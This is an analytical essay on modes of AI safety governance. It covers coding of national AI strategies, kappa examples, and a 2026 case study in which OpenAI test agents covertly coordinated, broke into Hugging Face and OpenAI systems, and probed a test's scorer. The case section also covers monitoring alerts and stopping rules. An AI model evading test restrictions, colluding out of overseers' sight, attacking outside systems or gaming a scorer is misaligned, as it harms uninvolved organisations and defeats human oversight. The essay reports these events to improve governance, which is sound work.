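Defenders of enabling can reply that voluntary practice gives legislators something to write into law. The 2023 commitments to the White House were meant to apply only until regulations on the same issues came into force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that new legislation increasingly builds these documents into its reporting requirements. California's SB 53, for example, requires a kind of document that developers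 had invented themselves.

Outside audits could follow the same path. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would make frontier developers hire licensed auditors to judge both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed them. Congress might find this easier to require once six companies have some experience of working with auditors. But the draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and it faced opposition from House Democrats and doubts among Republican leaders.

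The reply holds up better for the states than for the federal government, about which the critics have so far been right. SB 53 took effect just over two years after Anthropic's first framework, while the White House went from one set of voluntary promises in July 2023 to another in September 2026.

The accord's usefulness for a future law will depend partly on its wording. Stelling and colleagues found many frameworks so vague that outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A law that copied such wording would be vague too. The minimum standards due in January will be more useful to Congress if the companies publish them and make them specific enough for an auditor to identify a breach.

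## Measuring the mix of modes across many policies

To find out which mode of governing is most common in AI safety, a researcher has to gather many measures, assign each to a mode by the same written rules, and count the results. Social scientists call this coding.

Castán Broto and Bulkeley (2013), in *A survey of urban climate change experiments in 100 cities*, classified 627 projects by the four modes. Each project tried a new way of cutting emissions or preparing for a warmer climate. Local governments led 66% of the projects, but the survey also applied the modes to those led by companies and charities. This is a useful precedent for AI safety, where private firms do much of the governing. About 47% of the projects involved a formal partnership, and these were more likely to use enabling and less likely to use regulation.

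Nobody seems to have made an equivalent count for AI safety. But several studies have coded AI policy more generally, and their successes and mistakes show how to make one.

### Documents, units and rules

The choice of documents determines much of the result. A study that collected only statutes would find the regulatory mode almost everywhere, while one that collected only developers' safety frameworks would find mostly the internal mode. Castán Broto and Bulkeley spent an average of two days searching for each city's projects and covered six languages, but not Chinese or Russian, so a city that described its projects only in Chinese could seem inactive.

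In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues read 49 documents on AI policy from the European Union and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018. Governments, think tanks and consultancies were among those who wrote them. Five of the 49 came from one British parliamentary group and its partner organisation, so a simple count would give that group five times the weight of the House of Lords, which supplied one. Researchers should publish the full list of documents they use. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* describes its sample only as "15-20" strategies, so nobody can repeat the study exactly.

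The next decision is what to count as one item. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, counted 1,829 individual measures in the AI strategies of 22 countries and the European Union. China's strategy contained 219 measures and Austria's 10. Giving each strategy a single label would have hidden this difference, but adding up all the measures gives more weight to strategies that contain more of them. China, Japan and Hungary together supplied more than a quarter of the total. Calculating each mode's share within each country and then averaging those shares better describes the typical country.

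*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives each law, policy or other instrument its own row, but an international instrument can have several because countries may engage with it differently. Anyone counting instruments therefore has to count each treaty only once. For classifying measures by the four modes, the best unit is the smallest part of a measure that those it governs could refuse separately.

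Coders then need a codebook with a definition of each category and rules for difficult cases. The codebook for the middle-power study had reached version 14.5, which suggests how often such rules need revising. After each change, coders have to recheck the items they have already coded. The codebook also excludes national legislatures and has coders record the responsible government department instead. This helps readers who want to know whom to contact about a law, but it leaves researchers studying who governs AI without data on national parliaments.

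### Two coders and forty measures

In this invented example, a country has 40 AI safety measures, and two researchers, A and B, sort them into the four modes without seeing each other's answers. The rows of the table show A's choices and the columns show B's.

| | B: internal | B: regulatory | B: provision | B: enabling | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: internal | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| A: regulatory | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
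| A: provision | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A: enabling | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B's total | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 40 |

The coders agree on 8 + 10 + 6 + 8 = 32 measures, so their observed agreement is 32/40 = 0.80. But they would have agreed on some measures even if they had assigned the modes at random. Coder A chose the internal mode for 10 of the 40 measures and coder B for 9. If each had scattered those choices at random, both would have picked internal for a given measure with a probability of 10/40 × 9/40 = 90/1600. Doing the same for the other modes and adding the results gives the agreement to expect by chance:

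(10 × 9 + 12 × 11 + 8 × 9 + 10 × 11) / 1600 = 404/1600 = 0.2525

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.2525) / (1 − 0.2525) = 0.73

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to interrupt AI agents, explains that a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The coders in the example therefore achieved about 73% of the possible improvement over chance.

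The table of disagreements is often more useful than kappa. Four of the eight disagreements here are between provision and enabling. If all four concern grants, the codebook probably lacks a clear rule about money. A rule that grants count as provision would settle them, raising agreement to 36 out of 40 and kappa to 0.87. But the researchers should publish the original kappa of 0.73 and test the new rule on new measures, because two people who have just discussed four cases will naturally agree about them.

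Kappa also doesn't measure whether the coding rules are sensible. If two coders both followed a rule that every ministry document is regulatory, they would agree perfectly but misclassify every ministry information leaflet.

Kappa can look surprisingly low when most items belong to one category, as they might in a country that governs AI almost entirely through advice. Suppose each coder calls 34 of 40 measures enabling and 6 regulatory, and they agree on 30 of the enabling ones and 2 of the regulatory ones. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but expected agreement is now (34 × 34 + 6 × 6)/1600 = 0.745, so kappa falls to 0.22. *The Law of Stop* recommends reading kappa together with the plain agreement rate for this reason. In this case the low kappa also reflects a real disagreement, since the coders agreed on only 2 of the 10 measures that at least one of them called regulatory.

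Real policies can be much harder to code than the 40 invented measures. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) examined whether Australian universities' policies allowed particular uses of generative AI, with five possible answers ranging from permitted to clearly prohibited. A second coder agreed with the original classification in only 43 of 75 cases (57.3%), with a kappa of 0.395. The coders agreed in 88% of cases on a different question about disclosure.

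Of the 32 disagreements about permission, 16 were over whether a use was clearly prohibited or only a potential breach. AI safety rules that require "appropriate" safeguards would probably cause similar disagreements. A sensible response is to merge two categories that coders can't tell apart, or to publish the results under both readings. The researchers had double-coded only a quarter of their cases, and observed that correcting only those would have mixed two coding standards.

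### Counting and weighting

After discussing their disagreements, the two coders in the invented example settle on 10 internal measures, 11 regulatory, 10 provision and 9 enabling. The four modes are almost equal by this count, but the proportions change if the researchers weight each measure by its budget.

| Mode | Measures | Share of measures | Budget | Share of budget | Share without one supercomputer |
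|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 10 | 25% | £20 million | 10% | 25% |
| Regulatory | 11 | 27.5% | £30 million | 15% | 37.5% |
| Provision | 10 | 25% | £140 million | 70% | 25% |
| Enabling | 9 | 22.5% | £10 million | 5% | 12.5% |

Regulation has the most measures, but provision has by far the most money. Of provision's £140 million, £120 million pays for a single supercomputer. Without that purchase, regulation would also have the largest budget.

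Budgets are a poor measure of how much a government governs because they show only what it spends. A law that costs £1 million a year to enforce may make companies spend hundreds of millions. Budget figures are also often missing, and Castán Broto and Bulkeley found the information on costs and funding very fragmentary. A developer's decision to hold back a model has no public budget, although the lost sales may be enormous.

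Measures could also be weighted by the number of developers they cover or by whether a sanction backs them. Any such weighting depends on a judgement about what matters. So does the unweighted count, which treats a leaflet and a licensing law as equals, but readers can easily see that judgement and correct for it. Researchers should therefore report the unweighted count first, then a weighted count with all its weights listed. If the two counts rank the modes differently, as they do here, researchers shouldn't claim that any one mode dominates.

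### What national strategies promised

The largest studies cover strategies that governments published between 2016 and 2021, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. They show what governments said they would do before most of today's AI laws existed.

Djeffal and his colleagues sorted measures by Hood's four resources, with finance in place of treasure and information in place of nodality. Finance accounted for 941 instruments, about half the total, and 816 of these were direct public investments. Information accounted for 332, authority for 304 and organisation for 298. The total of 1,875 instruments exceeds the 1,829 measures because one measure can contain several instruments.

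The figure for authority includes instruments outside the regulatory mode. Of its 304 instruments, 146 were softer measures such as guidelines and policy frameworks. The 158 harder ones included immigration laws to attract skilled workers, which are binding but have little to do with making AI safe.

The study also compared each strategy with four ideal types of state. An entrepreneurial state invests in AI and helps to develop it, while a regulatory state makes binding rules and sets up oversight bodies. A market-oriented state leaves most of the work to companies, and a self-regulation-promoting state encourages them to make their own rules. Only four strategies matched a single type. Ten matched both the entrepreneurial and regulatory types, so many governments planned, at least on paper, to both promote AI and regulate it. This is good evidence against the common claim that governments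 have to choose between promoting a technology and regulating it.

Papyshev and Yarime coded 31 national strategies and found 13 functions of the state, which they grouped into three roles. Development includes research and digital infrastructure. Control includes ethics, regulation, data and national security. Promotion includes training, support for companies and direct funding. They also grouped the countries by role, with mostly EU countries in the control group, countries such as China, Japan and South Korea in the development group, and Britain and the United States in the promotion group.

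Some of their published shares have 34 as the denominator instead of 31. For example, they report that 24 of 34 strategies mention regulation. They probably calculated these shares before they finished selecting strategies. They began with 41 and dropped seven that they couldn't find in English, which left 34. They then dropped those of Spain, France and Slovakia because these covered more than AI.

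If the 24 strategies are all among the final 31, the share that mention regulation is 77%, not 71%. The mistake doesn't affect the general finding. Of the functions reported to appear in more than half of the strategies, the least common has a count of 20. Even if those 20 include all three excluded countries, the other 17 are still more than half of 31.

The scoring has a larger effect. The hand coding recorded whether a strategy mentioned a function, not how much the strategy planned to do about it. Promotion contains five functions and the other two roles four each, so a strategy that mentioned all 13 would score 38% for promotion and 31% for each of the others. Papyshev and Yarime averaged these scores with the results of a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together. The topic model assigned more than 70% of New Zealand's strategy to control, yet the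 final classification put the country under promotion. The hand coding must have scored promotion far higher than control, a disagreement that can't be seen in the average.

Sweden's results depend heavily on the categories used. The topic model assigned more than 70% of its strategy to control as well. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Djeffal and his colleagues scored Sweden only 0.18 as a regulatory state and 0.72 as one that promotes self-regulation. The two results are compatible because control includes non-binding ethical principles, which a government can issue without regulating anyone. In the four-mode scheme, ethical principles for companies would be enabling and a law with sanctions would be regulatory. None of the published totals can therefore be used as a count of modes, and a researcher would have to recode the original measures.

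Two other studies relied more on close reading than on counts. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (Radu, 2021) compared 12 strategies and found that all except the Chinese and American ones emphasised ethical principles. Ulnicane and her colleagues analysed their 49 documents using Borrás and Edler's list of state roles, and found the state described as a promoter and facilitator of AI, a guarantor against its risks, and a moderator that brings different groups into the discussion. Six people coded the documents and met regularly to compare results, but the article gives no kappa, so readers can't tell how often the coders disagreed at first. Ulnicane has since extended this approach to policy documents on generative AI.

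Elbehairy and colleagues list the roles that cities play in AI governance but don't count how often cities play each one. They started with 13 roles from research on innovation, such as buyer, user, gatekeeper and regulator, and adapted them to what municipal governments do about AI. They object that earlier researchers saw cities mainly as regulators or users, although some cities also develop AI tools with partners or audit other people's algorithms.

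The list could become a codebook, but the roles overlap. A buyer sets procurement criteria, and a gatekeeper sets standards that innovations must meet to go ahead. A city does both if it buys only AI systems that have passed a safety test. Two coders could reasonably disagree about how to classify such a city, so the codebook would have to either allow several roles or specify which one takes priority.

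### Coding with language models

Reading thousands of measures by hand takes months, so researchers now use language models for some of the coding. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how North Carolina made its AI plan, used one to code 49 AI governance documents for five features. The documents were published between 2020 and 2026 and total about 475,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Two researchers then each coded 10 randomly chosen documents for the same features. Their 100 yes-or-no decisions matched the model's in 97% of cases, with a kappa of 0.808.

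A kappa of 0.808 at 97% agreement means that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement, because most of the answers were the same. The check therefore contains few cases of the rarer answer, where a mistake would be most interesting. The researchers acknowledge that coding can't prove the model missed nothing important, and they read the key documents themselves. Anyone coding AI safety measures this way should check a larger share of the rare modes than of the common ones.

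Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score AI policy proposals on how strongly they emphasise five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Their tool shows users the criteria and weights behind each score. They found that commercial language models gave less nuanced results than a model they had calibrated to these criteria, and they warn that the commercial models' answers vary with the prompt. A study that uses such a model should therefore publish the prompt and the exact model version, and run the coding more than once.

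The tool measures emphasis, not whether a policy works or which modes it uses. A bill could mention safety on every page but only create an advisory board, while a short clause in a budget law could give an agency the power to ban a model.

### Stated and actual roles

The most serious limit of all these studies is that they rely on documents, which record intentions rather than actions. Ulnicane and her colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only the "rhetorical frame", which a researcher constructs from texts, and not the "action frame", which comes from watching what officials do. They take this distinction from the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön.

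In their example, many of the documents called for a wide range of people to take part in decisions about AI. But industry representatives largely dominated the group of 52 experts that the European Commission set up to advise on AI, and civil society had few seats. Coding the documents would have recorded an effort to involve society, while a list of the group's members would have suggested something closer to self-regulation.

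Radu found a similar gap in the national strategies. Governments claimed broad roles, such as leading the world in AI or overseeing its adoption, but were vague about the measures that would let them perform those roles. Only the strategies of China, France and the United States mentioned military interests, although at least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance, according to a 2019 index.

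A strategy can also be a poor guide to what a government does later. Djeffal and his colleagues scored the European Union's strategy 0.51 as a regulatory state, barely a match, and Indonesia's 0.90, the highest of all. The EU later passed the AI Act, which now lets the Commission fine developers and order models off the market. The coding may have been accurate about the EU's strategy, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict where strict AI law would come from.

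Relying on documents probably understates the internal mode in AI safety, since a developer can delay a dangerous model without publishing anything. It may overstate the enabling mode, because pledges and summits exist largely to attract attention. Castán Broto and Bulkeley note that their data came mostly from what organisations said about themselves online, which favours successes over failures. *Between Niti and Nyaya* dealt with part of the problem by interviewing officials, because documents rarely record the constraints on officials' decisions.

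Most of the studies also cover AI policy at large. In the 23 strategies that Djeffal and his colleagues coded, only 400 of the 1,829 measures, or 21.9%, referred to responsible governance. That category is much wider than preventing serious harm, since it includes using AI to improve urban life or give early warning of pollution. The finding that half of all instruments were financial is therefore very weak evidence of how governments handle dangerous models. Governments may well have spent most of their money on making AI more capable.

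A count for AI safety would first need a rule for what counts as a safety measure, and two coders should test that rule before they assign any modes. The count should also record each measure twice, once when it is announced and once when it is carried out. A company's promise to hire an outside auditor would count as announced on the day of the promise, and as carried out only when the auditor had started work. Comparing the two records would show which modes consist mainly of measures that were announced but not carried out.

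## Combining modes: a worked case from the incidents of 2026

A government can use all four modes of governing and still leave nobody in charge of switching off a dangerous test. Counting its measures won't reveal this gap, because a count covers what governments and companies have done, not what a particular danger requires. The new procedure below starts with what the danger requires, and the case that follows is its first trial.

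1. State the risk in one sentence that names who could cause the harm and who could suffer it.
2. List the tasks. Somebody has to detect the danger, inform the people it threatens, stop it, repair what allowed it, and learn enough to prevent a repeat.
3. For each task, ask who has the knowledge, who has the power, who has the staff and how fast they can act.
4. Assign a mode. If the organisation that creates the risk has everything the task needs, the internal mode can do it. If it lacks something, or has a reason to neglect the task, somebody else must compel it (regulatory), supply what is missing (provision), or persuade and inform it (enabling).
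5. Look for tasks that have no mode, and for tasks that depend on a single organisation. Give each of these a backup.

How fast a response needs to be depends on how fast the harm grows. An agency that needs a month to get an answer from a company can help the company learn from a three-day attack, but can't stop the attack.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations, and agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July test also took unauthorised actions on the internet. The risk is that an agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the computers of an organisation that never agreed to take part. The attack on Hugging Face suits the procedure because OpenAI and outside investigators have published long accounts of it.

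### Ten weeks at OpenAI

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of these experiments the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. On 12 May one of them left a note asking the others for a missing file, and an improvised message board developed from that note. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May.

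A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the company's network, but those on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed.

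By 8 July agents had set up a new channel. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

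Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's next alarm came three days later. By then, agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July.

The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and part of the test was broken. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the attack came from those 198. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and refused to join. One agent hesitated but went ahead after another gave it permission, so a developer can't rely on its agents' moral objections as a safeguard.

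### Who could have acted

The next table lists answers to the four questions for this risk, with times taken from the attack. Less than three days passed between the first message on the new board and the first break-in, and a day later the agents had spread through several parts of Hugging Face's systems.

| Task | Knowledge | Power | Staff | Time available | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer, which can read its agents' reasoning; later the victim | The developer | The developer | Under three days | Internal |
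| Inform | Whoever notices first | Either company can speak; a legislature can require it | Both companies | About a day | Regulatory duty, with enabling for wider warnings |
| Stop | The developer | The developer; a regulator if the law covers unreleased models | The developer | Hours | Internal, with a regulatory backup |
| Repair | Each company for its own systems | The same | Security teams and outside advisers | Days to weeks | Internal, with enabling between companies |
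| Learn | The developer, which holds the records | The developer, or an authority that can demand the records | A few outside specialists | Months | Provision and regulatory |

The developer appears in every row, and nobody else could have acted in time on the two most urgent tasks, detecting and stopping. No outsider could have read the agents' messages on 9 July, which is a problem for some critics of self-governance who would like to take these tasks away from developers. Outsiders can, however, make sure that the developer is watching and that it stops when it should.

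The record looks rather different from the plan. In the next table, "None" means that OpenAI, METR and the European Commission have described no such measure.

| Task | Internal | Regulatory | Provision | Enabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | OpenAI's staff in late May, and its alerts of 27 June and 19 July | None | None | None |
| Inform | None | None | None | Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July; OpenAI's on 21 July |
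| Stop | OpenAI began ending the tests on 19 July and later paused some training | None | None | None |
| Repair | Stricter isolation and monitoring at OpenAI | None | None | OpenAI's warning to the maker of the faulty software |
| Learn | OpenAI's technical report | The European Commission's questions in the autumn | The investigation by METR and Redwood Research | Publication of both reports |

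The two disclosures are enabling because they only informed others. The outside investigation is provision because OpenAI could have refused it. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser, which is internal because OpenAI was governing its own response.

Detection failed even though OpenAI had the knowledge and the staff. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the first break-in, and the people who understood the message board were not the people who handled the outage. OpenAI also had programs that read its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have called in the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and a detector adjusted to one attack will do well on that attack.

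A faster reporting duty would have helped less than it seems, because OpenAI went public about a day after it made the connection, and New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The delay came before OpenAI made the connection. If a 72-hour clock had started on 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in, and an official could have asked why the test was still running. The scope of a reporting duty therefore matters more than its deadline. It should cover an agent that gets out of its test environment, even if the agent has not yet harmed anyone outside.

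The decision to stop was entirely OpenAI's. After the attack, it locked away the model chiefly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. These pauses were costly, but they came after the damage was done. OpenAI says it added new safeguards partly because of the expected abilities of its Astra model, so we can't attribute all of this restraint to the attack.

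### An investigation on the developer's terms

The outside investigators helped OpenAI understand its own models better. In an update of 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the agents' behaviour. The investigators first spent two days at the company. They raised questions about the data, and OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data, until they had about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI then used some of their findings in its own report.

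The two accounts differ on what drove the agents. OpenAI stresses that they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the automatic scorer worked, since many agents already had the answer but thought the scorer would reject it. OpenAI describes this reasoning too, but the difference in emphasis affects which fixes seem most useful. Hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them. Removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for reporting broken ones would do more. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks.

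The terms of METR's investigation also left out some of the most important questions. It covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, but not OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned repairs. It therefore could not establish why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the main public account of that decision is OpenAI's own. OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

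METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A public authority that can demand records doesn't need an invitation, so it has less reason to worry about this. But it would have needed people able to make sense of more than a thousand very long records. Even METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

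The investigation therefore supported public regulation well but would be a poor substitute for it. The European Commission's questions in November covered some of what was missing. They came almost four months after the attack, which is slow, but learning can wait that long, unlike the other tasks.

### Acting before the law requires it

No regulator appears to have ordered OpenAI to pause its training or give METR access, but OpenAI may still have acted with the law in mind. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for cases where companies govern themselves because they expect legislators or officials to step in if they don't. Héritier and Lehmkuhl explain in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* that the shadow can be a threat of unwelcome legislation or an inducement, and that the effect of a threat depends on how likely companies think the legislation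 is.

Suppose a new law would cost a developer £100 million, and the developer puts the chance of the law passing at 50% if it does nothing and 20% if it acts voluntarily. Voluntary action then saves it an expected (0.5 − 0.2) × £100 million = £30 million, and is worth doing if it costs less than that. The saving is zero if the law has no chance of passing or is certain to pass whatever the developer does, although in the second case the developer may start preparing to comply. The threat of a law therefore encourages voluntary action only if the developer finds the threat credible and believes it can avoid the law by behaving well.

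There is reasonable evidence for this from European industry. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in the plastics and paper industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the agreements were in place, nobody in government monitored either industry strictly or threatened sanctions for breaking them. The plastics agreement was ineffective, while the paper agreement worked because companies had strong market incentives to keep it. A threat can therefore get companies to make an agreement without getting them to keep it, so somebody has to keep up the pressure unless companies have a commercial reason to comply.

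Héritier and Lehmkuhl add that a threat weakens when the authorities behind it disagree. In the European case, the Commission's environment department would have preferred a law, while its enterprise department liked self-regulation. The authorities American developers face are more divided. The White House prefers voluntary agreements, some states have passed laws, and the European Commission can impose fines. A developer that dislikes one authority's demands can reasonably hope that another will block them.

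The timing rules out the most direct version of this explanation for OpenAI's conduct in July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and had invited METR by 29 July, but the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August. OpenAI may have acted in anticipation of those powers, but it had other reasons too. Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems, and any company would want to repair the damage. The threat of law is a more plausible explanation for inviting outside investigators, since OpenAI didn't need them to repair its systems.

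We can't separate these motives from one case, because we don't know what OpenAI would have done if no law had been coming. A better test would compare how several developers handled similar incidents under different laws, or how one developer handled them before and after a law took effect. Internal messages from July would also help if they showed what executives expected regulators to do. We also can't tell from this case how often such attacks happen. We know about this one partly because the victim noticed it and spoke up. A smaller organisation might have missed it, and a developer that never made the connection could not have disclosed it.

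The same weakness affects any regulator that waits for complaints. Héritier and Lehmkuhl distinguish constant inspection, which they call police patrol, from relying on others to raise the alarm. Relying on alarms is cheaper, but when Hugging Face raised the public alarm in July, the agents had already been inside its servers. A regulator needs some inspection as well when the first victim of a risk may suffer serious harm.

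### Whether anyone can do the job

Putting a task in the regulatory column doesn't mean that a regulator can perform it. *The two orders of governance failure* describes two kinds of failure. In the first, the mode doesn't suit the problem, as when a yearly audit is meant to stop an attack that unfolds over a few days. In the second, the mode is suitable but the government lacks the skills or resources to use it. A law that let an agency halt tests of unreleased models would fail this way if the agency had no engineers who could tell a dangerous test from a harmless one. The first kind of failure calls for another mode, and the second calls for money and staff.

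In *The Achilles Heel of Governance*, Howlett and Ramesh (2014) further divide capacity into nine kinds, made up of three skills (analytical, managerial and political) at each of three levels (the individual, the organisation and the wider system). They argue that each mode has one kind it can't work without. Governing by law depends on a sound system of accountability, with clear rules and competent officials, while governing through networks depends on managers who can hold together people who don't have to obey them.

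Howlett and Ramesh's modes are legal, market, corporatist and network, so they only partly match the four used here. Legal governance is close to the regulatory mode and network governance overlaps with enabling, but the internal mode has no clear counterpart. The paper also does not test its claims about critical capacities, which are hypotheses drawn from earlier research, but they still help to explain what happened in July. One of the nine capacities is an organisation's ability to store information and pass it to those who need it. Howlett and Ramesh had public agencies in mind, but OpenAI lacked this capacity when its outage team didn't know what other colleagues had seen in May and June. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accordingly includes a plan to centralise its incident response.

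They also warn that switching or mixing modes is "non-trivial", because one mode may compensate for another's weakness or make it worse. METR's work compensated for a weakness at OpenAI. The combination would do harm if an understaffed regulator came to depend on investigations that developers can redact, and then lost the ability to conduct its own.

A comparison of two cities provides some evidence that capacity changes which modes a government can use. In *Cities and climate change*, Eckersley (2017) compared Newcastle upon Tyne with Gelsenkirchen through 34 interviews, mostly with senior council managers. The cities have similar populations and histories of coal mining, and both aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by more than 20% between 2005 and 2020. But Gelsenkirchen's council had kept far more control over local services. It and two neighbouring towns owned 49.9% of the local energy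 company, and they used that stake to write a renewable energy target into the company's contract. Newcastle had no such stake and depended on the goodwill of national power companies and their customers.

Neither Newcastle's council nor Gelsenkirchen's could force private landlords to insulate their buildings. Newcastle tried persuasion and made little progress. In Gelsenkirchen, hedge funds and listed companies that owned a fifth of the city's homes were working with the council on energy efficiency, and officials credited the council's standing as the city's elected representative. If they are right, persuasion works better for a government that people are used to obeying. But this is the officials' own explanation, and the city also had more homes than it needed, which may have given landlords a reason to make theirs more attractive.

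The source of the capacity is just as relevant. In *Power and capacity in local climate governance*, Eckersley distinguishes autonomy, the freedom to decide, from capacity, the ability to carry out a decision. The federal government funded 90% of Gelsenkirchen's climate strategy budget, and the city could still choose its own projects. Newcastle gained legal freedom in 2011 while its funding fell, and came to rely more on others, especially its university. The university led on sustainability at a large city-centre development, and shaped it more around scientific research than around the council's goals for low-carbon living and social inclusion.

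A comparison of two cities can't separate the effect of capacity from other differences between England and Germany, and this one measures influence over policy rather than carbon emissions. Even so, the case of the university should worry anyone designing an AI regulator. An agency that borrows its experts and computers from developers may find that developers also decide what it studies. Making the agency independent of ministers would not help if it had no budget of its own. The American testing centre has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart, so it is in more danger of letting developers decide what it studies.

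### Filling the empty boxes

For agents that escape from tests, the most urgent gap is that nobody else can stop a test if the developer fails to. A regulator that could switch off a developer's tests would need staff on call day and night who understood each test, and no government is close to having them. A government would need much less capacity to require every developer to have a stopping rule, follow it and keep a log for inspectors to read. Developers would still be the ones to stop their tests, but they would face a sanction if they ignored their own alarms.

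OpenAI has written a rule that could serve as a model. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that the alarm was false, provided the system had rated the alert severe enough. OpenAI can currently change the rule whenever it likes, but a law requiring the rule would prevent that.

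Informing and learning need public capacity sooner. A reporting duty does little good without an office that reads the reports and can warn likely victims the same day. An investigator with the right to see a company's records could examine the questions that METR's terms excluded, and could hire METR or a similar group to read them. Britain's planned National Agentic Security Unit might grow into such a body, though its budget will not pay for many staff if it has to compete with developers to hire them.

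It would also help for a government to hire the staff before it passes the reporting duty, because otherwise it would collect warnings it couldn't act on. The staff could begin with voluntary reports and learn what to ask for. In the meantime, developers could publish how many severe alerts they receive, how many turn out to be false and how often they stop a test. If nearly all the alerts are false, tired staff may start dismissing them just before the thirty minutes run out, and the monitors will need to improve before the rule becomes law.
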